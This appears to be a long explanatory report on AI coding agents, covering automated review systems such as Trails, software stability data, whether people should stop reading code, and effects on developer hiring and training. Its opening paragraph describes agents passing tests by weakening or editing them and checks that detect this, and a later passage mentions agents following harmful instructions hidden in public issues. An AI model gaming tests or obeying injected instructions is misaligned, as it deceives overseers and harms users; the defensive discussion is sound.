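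An agent can also make a test pass by weakening it. *Continuous evals in CI*, course material from Anthropic, shows how to watch for this. Its checks run every night and whenever someone proposes a change to the agent's instructions. Each check starts from an older version of the project and inspects the agent's work. One looks for lines deleted from existing tests, and others look for private data in the logs. The script grades the work with a copy of the checks made before any run, so the agent can't pass by editing them. These checks test the agent and its instructions in general, so the team still has to test each change.

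### How Trails replaces the pull request

Entire released Trails in October 2026 to address the review problem. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Entire öffnet Forge*, Dohmke argues that pull requests stop working when coding agents and review agents comment on each other's work. He says the discussion becomes a log that only agents read, with nothing useful for the person who has to decide on the merge.

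A trail begins with a written idea or when an agent pushes (sends) its commits to the server. The stated goal stays attached to the work until the merge. On every push, several review agents examine the code independently, and each gives a score with its reasons. In many of its own repositories, Entire uses scores called "Security", "Slop" and "Human Review Required". Its product page also shows scores for risk, test coverage and "intent drift", presumably how far the code has moved from the stated goal.

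The review agents also report individual findings, each with a severity and a location in the code. The coding agent can fix the code and push again, which starts another round of scoring. Entire advertises this as letting agents "loop until evals are green". Someone can also dismiss a finding but has to give a reason.

Each repository has gates, conditions that a change must meet before it can be merged. A team can require that no findings remain open, that the automated tests pass, or that a person approves the change. The sample on Entire's page has a named human approver, so Trails removes people from the process only if a team sets it up that way.

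Suppose the delivery-address change adds 1,200 lines. The first push gets a poor security score because one page shows an address without checking whose it is. The agent adds the missing check in 15 lines and pushes again. The score improves and the change passes the gates. The developer reads the goal, the scores, the finding and those 15 lines, then approves the merge after reading about 1 percent of the code.

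This is safe only if the review agents catch what the developer would have caught. Using several agents helps if they make different mistakes. If each of three agents misses one serious flaw in five, and their misses are unrelated, only one serious flaw in 125 will get past all three. If they all miss the same flaws, three agents are no better than one.

The agents that write the code and those that review it are likely to make related mistakes, because Trails runs its review agents on Claude Code and Codex, which also write much of the code. Entire's *Run Cross-Agent Reviews on Agent Work*, a tutorial for an earlier review command, gives an example in which Codex writes the program, Codex and Claude Code review it, and Codex combines the two reviews into a verdict. A misunderstanding from the writing step could carry over into Codex's review and its verdict. Developers can choose other agents,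 and they still decide which findings to fix.

Repeated scoring is another weakness. If a flawed change has a 10 percent chance of a good score on each run, and the flaw remains, it has a 47 percent chance of at least one good score in six runs. Trails shows the latest six runs, so a developer can see whether the scores have settled. A single good score after five bad ones should make a developer suspicious, but this check works only if someone looks at the scores.

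Hosting and Trails are free during the preview, according to Cornelißen, but teams pay in advance for the models behind the review agents. When the credit runs out, those agents stop reviewing code while everything else continues, so a team that relies on them would want a gate that blocks the merge when a score is missing.

Dohmke also proposes keeping the agents' sessions, which Entire stores as Checkpoints. In *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* (2026), he calls session logs the most important artifact in software development and predicts that they will make reviews much faster. They probably would speed up the review of Dolezal's retry limit, because the reviewer could look up why the agent changed it. A log is less useful for finding the missing access check, since it would contain nothing about the check if the agent never considered it.

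### What happens to review and stability

The best evidence on code review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies by two Harvard economists. It uses 300 million records of work from Jellyfish's customers, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries. Because companies adopted AI at different times, the study could compare changes at companies that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at companies that had not. This accounts for constant differences between companies, but a company may have made other changes at the same time as it adopted agents.

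Code completion and agents both made developers more productive at coding, but only part of that gain resulted in more finished software. With agents, this was because code reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The agents' code may have gone through more revisions because it was worse, because the changes were bigger, or because reviewers were more careful with code no person had written. In any of these cases, reviewers at these companies were still finding things to correct in the agents' work, which is a reason to hesitate before removing the reviewers.

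Code that has passed review looks better. In the study of 215 open-source repositories, merged lines written by agents lasted slightly longer than those written by people. The two results are compatible if reviewers catch the problems before the merge. The agents' lines may also last longer because developers leave code alone when they don't understand it.

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year, studies what happens after release. It distinguishes throughput, or how quickly changes reach users, from stability, or how often releases cause failures and how much unplanned repair work follows. According to *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a summary by Encore, which sells development tools, in 2024 each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 percent fall in throughput and a 7.2 percent fall in stability.

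A year later, the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput was rising with AI adoption, but stability was still falling. Its results came from nearly 5,000 people in the industry and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The report concluded that AI is an "amplifier" that makes strong organisations stronger and the problems of weak ones worse.

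DORA relies on self-reports and compares respondents who use AI more with those who use it less, so it can't show that AI caused the instability. Still, the explanation in Google Cloud (2025) is plausible: faster coding produces more changes, and teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback release more of them with faults. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA's outreach, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

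A team that makes more changes will have more failures, even if each change is as reliable as before. Anthropic's merges rose about twelvefold, from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September (Nesbitt, *This Week in Source Control*, 2026). To have no more failures per day than in May, Anthropic would have had to cut its failure rate per merge by more than 90 percent.

DORA collected its 2025 data before the release of the models that led many developers to stop typing code. More recent figures come from CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code changes. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from its newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million runs of that service in August 2026. At the start of the year, developers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate of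 runs on customers' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner.

That suggests some of the instability DORA found was temporary. But CircleCI has no comparison group of teams without AI, and a successful run shows only that the code passed its existing tests. Most teams also weren't delivering faster. Activity on unfinished branches (separate copies where people or agents work on a change) had risen 40 percent since the first quarter, as developers started more work than they could review and merge.

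In Atlassian's 2026 survey, the share of developers who reported that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI's output. Models improved a great deal during that year, so it would be odd if the tools had become less useful. Developers may now count the time they spend on corrections, or they may no longer remember how long the work took by hand. METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them, so the 42-point fall is poor evidence about the true saving.

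#### Faults that stability figures miss

A security flaw can go years without doing visible harm. If the web shop shows any customer's address to anyone who changes a number in the page's URL, the shop keeps working and looks perfectly stable until someone tries it. To estimate how common such flaws are, researchers have to search for them in comparable samples of AI-written and human-written code, which DORA's survey doesn't do.

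Duplicated code is just as hard to see from outside. An agent that doesn't find the shop's existing postcode check may write a second one, and both will work at first. If the postal service changes its format a year later and someone updates only one copy, half of the site will start to reject valid addresses. The fault would be counted against that update, although the original change introduced it.

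On the podcast DevOps Paradox, in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic said that an agent also reads how a team already works and produces more of the same. If the team's tests are "flaky", meaning they pass or fail at random, the agent writes more flaky tests. A new company like Entire has little bad code for agents to imitate, so its results may be better than a bank's with the same agents.

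### Whether people should stop reading code

The programmer Thorsten Ball argued in September 2026 that people should stop reading code. Dohmke has based his product on a similar assumption. When Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, said he didn't look at much of its AI-written code, Dohmke told The Information that this could soon become normal for most people who develop applications.

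Simple arithmetic supports them. At five minutes each, reading 30,000 merges would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 people. At May's volume, it would have taken 26 people. Five minutes is also too short to review a sizable change. Reviewers who try to keep up will start approving changes they have only glanced at, so requiring a person to read every change may not ensure that it gets read.

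Reading is also a poor way to check some changes. One sample change on Entire's product page adds 832 lines and deletes 41,678 to remove an old set of routes, the addresses through which other programs reach a service. A reviewer mainly needs to know whether anything still depends on the deleted lines, and searching the code and running the tests can show that much better than reading them all.

Supporters could add that developers have stopped reading code before, since hardly anyone reads the processor instructions that a compiler produces from a program. The comparison is limited because a programming language has exact rules, so a compiler that changes what a program does has a bug, while a request in English leaves many choices open. The code may be the only place where anyone can see which choices the agent made.

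The engineer Alex Ewerlöf disagrees in the essay "Coding is not solved", arguing that nobody understands the system if nobody reads the code. Armin Ronacher, whose agent built the rate limiter without jitter, also warned that agents make it easy to build systems that seem to work but whose behaviour when running is unclear.

One reply is that people can ask an agent to explain the system when they need to understand it. Entire is working on this with an extension that links earlier sessions to a map of the code, so an agent can look up why a passage is the way it is and what broke last time. For everyday questions, this will often be faster than asking a colleague. It is less reassuring when the system has failed and the agent has already tried and been unable to fix it, because someone then has to judge whether the agent's explanation is right.

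Banks still run COBOL systems whose programmers have retired, so a company can survive without people who know its code well. But decades of use have exposed faults in those systems, and banks change them slowly. A team that merges unread code hundreds of times a day has neither advantage.

A better reply is that models can test software more thoroughly than people do. An agent can write hundreds of tests for the delivery-address feature, covering cases such as an address with no house number or two customers saving at the same moment, and run them all on every push, which few people have the patience to do. Such tests could also have found Ronacher's missing jitter by simulating thousands of programs retrying at once.

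An agent can check its own code best when there is an independent standard of what is right. If it moves a program to a new language, it can run the old and new versions on a million inputs and compare the results. A reviewer reading the code would be unlikely to do better. With a new feature, there is no old version to compare. If the agent wrongly thinks that a second address should replace the first, it will write code that replaces the address and tests that pass when it does. Adding more such tests would not expose the mistake, but a person who tried the feature for a minute would notice it.

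Ball's advice therefore suits some code better than other code. A team can reasonably leave a testing tool or a converted program unread if the automated checks are good. In code that handles payments, access rights or the deletion of customers' data, a single missed fault can cost more than paying people to read the code for years. Trails has a "Human Review Required" score for such cases, but an agent then decides what people need to see. A fixed rule that a person always reads changes to certain files would be safer, because it doesn't depend on a model detecting the danger.

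### The load on open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source projects can't cut back on reviewing code as easily as a company can, because they receive changes from strangers and often know nothing about the person or agent behind them. A contributor may spend two minutes asking an agent for a change that takes the maintainer half an hour to check. Ten such changes in a week would take the maintainer five hours.

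Dolezal notes that GitHub's monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion by August. Much of that is private work that no volunteer has to review, but agents' share of pull requests has also risen fast in the open-source code that other programs rely on. Projects were rejecting a smaller share of pull requests at the same time, so maintainers may struggle more with the number of agents' changes than with their quality.

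The simplest defence is to limit volume. GitRoot, a small program for hosting repositories, now lets users cap how many branches anonymous contributors can push. A cap applies to good and bad contributions alike, but it protects the maintainer's time. Projects can also accept changes only from people they know, though they then lose newcomers who might have become maintainers.

Automated review could take over some of the reading, but it creates cost and security problems for public projects. If a project ran review agents on every push from a stranger, strangers would decide how much it spent on models. Automation can also give attackers a way in. In October 2026, Forgejo, an open-source code-hosting platform, fixed a flaw that let a review on a pull request trigger an automated job that ran as trusted on any commit, including one from a stranger's copy of the project.

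Hutchison found that the rule against merging also gives Vycari's system some protection in public repositories. Anyone can file an issue there, and an agent that reads issues may follow harmful instructions hidden in one. If the agent can't merge, a person has at least one chance to notice.

### How a team could test whether reading less is safe

A team could start by testing an AI reviewer without acting on its decisions. *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* describes a product from Dash0, a monitoring company. The product scores pull requests and approves those that meet the team's rules. It starts in a dry run, in which it only comments what it would have decided. People still review every change, so the team can count how often the AI would have approved one in which a reviewer found a serious fault.

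A dry run can't reveal faults that both the AI and the reviewer miss. To check for those, the team could plant faults, such as a missing access check or a wrong rounding of prices, and see how many the automated checks catch. If they catch all of 300 planted faults, the true miss rate for that kind of fault is probably below 1 percent, since the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The test gives little information about kinds of fault that nobody planted.

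The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. The team would randomly choose half of the changes that the AI approves for a human to review, and merge the other half without human review. It would then follow both groups for several months, count failures and security flaws, and measure the repair work and the time taken to fix each fault. It should also record how serious each fault was, because one leak of customer data matters more than 20 misaligned buttons.

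Few teams make enough changes to test whether unread ones cause more faults. If 2 percent of the changes that people read cause a fault, a team needs about 3,800 changes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent among the unread ones. Filestage merges 300 pull requests a month, so it would need more than two years, and by then it would be using different models. Anthropic merges that many changes in about six hours, though it would still have to wait for the faults to appear. Entire has an obvious interest in the answer and could pool data from its customers if they agreed to take part.

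Such a trial would address only part of Ewerlöf's objection, because the harm from not understanding a system may appear only when something unusual goes wrong. A team can rehearse for that by breaking a copy of its system in a way the agents haven't seen, telling the agents to give one plausible but wrong explanation, and timing how long people take to find the real cause. If that time grows from one quarter to the next while the number of faults stays low, the team may later need the hours it is saving on review to deal with its next serious failure.

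## Employment, hiring and training of developers

If agents write nine-tenths of a company's code, the company may seem able to manage with a tenth of its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call this kind of reasoning a "simplistic mental model" and argue that the AI share has almost nothing to do with job losses. The number of developers a company needs depends on how much software it wants and how much each developer can produce:

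developers needed = amount of software ÷ software per developer

If each developer worked 1.37 times as fast, as in the earlier time calculation, a company would need 27 percent fewer developers to produce the same amount of software, or the same number to produce 37 percent more.

Cheaper software usually leads people to buy more of it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If developers' work is the only cost and customers get the whole saving, then:

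developers after ÷ developers before = speed-up^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Developers work 1.37 times as fast | Developers work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 percent fewer developers | 68 percent fewer |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 17 percent more | About three times as many |

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have created more jobs for developers because demand for software has been elastic enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue. They contrast software with farming, where machines destroyed most jobs because people can eat only so much. Dohmke's 2024 remark about his developers' long backlogs also suggests that companies want more software than they can afford to build.

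The extra demand may arrive late, however. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) think it is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. They also discuss bank tellers, whose number stayed flat from about 1980 as cash machines spread. Cash machines made branches cheaper to open, and new branches needed some tellers. But the number of tellers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of bank jobs, so a technology can hold back an occupation's growth for decades without shrinking it.

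### What developers do when they stop typing

Dohmke said in 2023 that Copilot would not replace developers, but harsher advice later circulated under his name, that developers should embrace AI or get out of the career. Both statements can be right if companies still need developers but want them to do different work.

For the web shop's delivery-address feature, someone still has to specify what the agent should build and settle design questions, such as whether an old order keeps its original address when the customer edits the saved one. A developer then tells the agent which parts of the program it may change, tries the result and judges whether it is ready for customers.

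Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI has mainly reduced the work of executing. They cite a review of studies in which coding took between 9 and 61 percent of developers' time. They also cite a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with agents, in which requests to understand existing code (19 percent) were more common than requests for new code (13 percent). Those developers volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical.

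On *Lenny's Podcast* in November 2026, Willison (2026) gave a similar list of skills that engineers still need. They have to know what is possible and worth building, weigh the trade-offs, and make the result fast and secure. He said only the ability to type out the code is "sort of fading away", though for many people that was the best part of the job. He credited his engineering skills for how fast he can work with agents.

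This is a good argument that experienced engineers are valuable, but it doesn't show how many of them companies need. If experience lets one engineer direct agents that do the work of four people, a company may value that engineer highly but have much less need for the other three.

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in June 2026, go further and predict that better models will not shrink the work of deciding and delivering. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can have it made cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions. That is plausible for deciding what to build, but their case is weaker for delivering. They think delivering will stay with people because teams must answer for what they release, but a company can remain accountable for its software while employing fewer people to check it. McCreary had stopped reading his agents' code by that summer.

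### Layoffs, total employment and job advertisements

Company announcements are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has replaced. Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, and its chief executive mainly blamed AI, citing AI's 65 percent share of new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and that 150 of the lost jobs were in various roles in the augmented reality division. Cuts caused by coding agents would more likely have hit programmers across the company.

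New York added a question about AI to its mass-layoff form in March 2025. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked the box, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers who lost their jobs in that period. Employers may have reasons not to tick it, but the number is still very low. Layoff figures would also miss much of the effect, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave.

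Crane and Soto therefore looked at total employment. They used a monthly US household survey to count "coders", meaning people in occupations that involve a lot of programming, who make up about 3.7 percent of American workers. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year. Since then it has grown by about 1 percent a year.

Part of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To check, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. After ChatGPT's release, actual employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than this estimate, relative to the earlier trend. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 jobs.

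Many would-be coders found other work, so Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Their result is also sensitive to the definition of a coder. When they made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance.

Lemire (2026) notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that the United States had more software developers per capita in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. This is compatible with Crane and Soto's finding, because an occupation can keep growing while falling behind its earlier trend.

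Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15 percent between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase over the year to May 2026.

The recovery may since have ended. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Its data come from technology companies around the world, whereas Indeed's figures cover all kinds of American employers, so some of the difference may come from the sample.

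### The youngest developers

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with, and divide them into five groups.

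Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19 percent figure covers the whole of the most exposed group, which includes accountants, receptionists and customer service staff as well as software developers, although people often cite it as a figure for developers alone. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers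 at 20 percent.

A fall of that size hardly affects the total number of developers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of everyone in the dashboard's sample. If they made up the same proportion of developers, losing a fifth of them would reduce the total by 1.5 percent, which a little growth among older developers would offset. So Lemire can be right that there is no mass unemployment even if beginners are having a very hard time.

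Companies in the sample cut the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The declines were largest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, as developers do with agents, instead of working through them with it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has changed since its first version in August 2025. In November 2025, it reported a relative decline of 16 percent after adjusting for changes at each company. The newer figure of 19 percent has no such adjustment, so the two aren't directly comparable. By the newer measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points.

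Willison had predicted that mid-career engineers would be in the most trouble. In November he was no longer sure and thought it might be juniors instead, which fits the payroll data much better.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the gap. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, two papers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after rates started rising but before ChatGPT's release.

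The revised study tests several explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | How far the most exposed fifth fell behind, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

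Interest rates make almost no difference in this test, though the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is a better reason to doubt that rates explain all of it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, also argue that rates poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

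Education matters much more, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt occupations full of graduates. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Over-hiring makes it especially hard to draw conclusions about software, because technology companies hired a great many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap when they left out technology companies, and again when they left out computer occupations. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond software. It doesn't rule out over-hiring as a partial cause of the fall in employment among young developers, because the second test excludes them.

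Crane and Soto found that total employment in industries with many coders was roughly in line with its pre-pandemic trend, which is consistent with companies correcting earlier over-hiring. But a general correction should have affected coders and their colleagues alike, and coder employment weakened relative to that of other workers in the same industries. A change in American tax law is harder to rule out as a cause. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over several years, which made developers in particular more expensive. Evidence on the effect of this change is sparse and mixed.

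The fall in technology shares came too late to explain any of these employment figures. According to The Next Web, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, but the payroll data end in June. Falling shares could have contributed to the stall that Rachitsky reported a few days later, but companies rarely change their hiring plans that fast.

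ADP's customers also differ from American employers in general. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in a large national survey. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many developers, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP sample and 21.3 in the survey.

The timing suggests that AI's effect grew later than the headline comparison with November 2022 implies. With the broadest set of adjustments, the declines in occupations exposed to AI become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to other causes. The gap Crane and Soto found also widened mainly from mid-2024. AI is probably responsible for part of the fall in young developers' employment since then, but nobody has a reliable estimate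 of how much.

Even if AI has reduced the hiring of beginners, agents may not have already been doing their work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI they had put into use. A company that expects to need fewer developers in two years may stop hiring beginners now.

### Fewer computing students

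Students seem to have noticed the weak job market for beginners. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released in October. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 percent. The undergraduate figures imply a fall of about 7 percent in the first year, so the undergraduate decline is speeding up.

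*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) attributed the drop to AI, as did other press coverage. The timing fits, and undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, so a shortage of young people is not the reason. But enrolment data don't show why students chose their subjects. News of layoffs may have put some students off, and those layoffs resulted from interest rates and over-hiring as well as AI. Graduate computing programmes also recruit heavily from abroad, so visa rules may account for some of their larger decline.

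The drop in enrolment can't explain why companies now employ fewer young developers, because most of the missing students would not have graduated yet. Computing was one of the fastest-growing subjects until recently, so the number of graduates looking for work was probably still rising while jobs for them disappeared. Most students who started in 2026 will graduate around 2030, when fewer graduates will be competing for jobs.

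Chelsea Troy, a Mozilla engineer who teaches at the University of Chicago, told Lorica in *The Real Impact of AI on the Developer Job Market* (2026) that her graduate students ask how to apply for early-career jobs, how employers will evaluate them and how they can earn promotion. Troy has been an engineer for almost two decades, and she said her own experience doesn't equip her to answer because applying for a first job was so different when she started.

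### Learning without the routine work

Beginners used to learn on small jobs, such as adding a field to a form or writing tests for a colleague's function. Employers got useful code, and beginners learned from reviewers' corrections and from seeing what broke. An AI agent can now do these jobs in minutes, so employers have much less reason to give them to people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If AI can supply textbook knowledge but not experience, employers will want people with experience, which beginners can get only if someone hires them.

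Lars Faye makes a more fundamental objection, that relying on AI prevents people from becoming experts. On this view, even a beginner who gets a job may never learn to recognise bad code if they direct agents all day. Nearly all the accounts of developers who stopped typing code come from people who had written it by hand for many years, which gives Faye's objection some support.

However, today's experts all learned to code by hand because there was no other way, so their careers are not evidence that other ways fail. Agents also make some lessons much quicker. A beginner could ask an agent to build a rate limiter like Ronacher's, with and without jitter, then predict what will happen when a thousand programs retry at once and run both versions the same afternoon. Writing one version by hand might have taken a week. The prediction is essential because a beginner who only reads the agent's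 explanation may mistake it for their own understanding.

Another reply, based on Willison's list, is that if typing code is the skill that matters least, beginners may not need years of it to learn about security or trade-offs. Faye's argument is most convincing when the agent is stuck, since someone then has to find the fault without its help. Beginners could practise for this by writing and repairing some code by hand, even if the agent's version goes into the product.

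In InfoQ's *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work*, Microsoft programmer Scott Hanselman suggests that the software industry organise such training through preceptorship, as nursing does. A preceptor is an experienced nurse who supervises a new nurse's work with real patients and hands over more responsibility as the newcomer improves. At the web shop, the beginner might specify the delivery-address feature and direct the agent, while the preceptor asks how one customer could get another's address and waits for the beginner to find out.

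This would keep the most useful part of the old arrangement, an expert's comments on real work. It would also cost more, because the value of the beginner's code no longer covers the cost of the expert's time. A preceptor who spends five hours a week with one beginner uses an eighth of a 40-hour week that could have gone to directing several agents.

A company that pays to train a developer may lose them to a competitor that trains nobody. Nurses need a licence and supervised practice before they can work, whereas most software companies can hire whomever they like. Employers could share the cost of training, or ask developers to stay for a few years in return. They will have more reason to do so if the smaller classes now entering college make experienced developers scarce and expensive in the 2030s.
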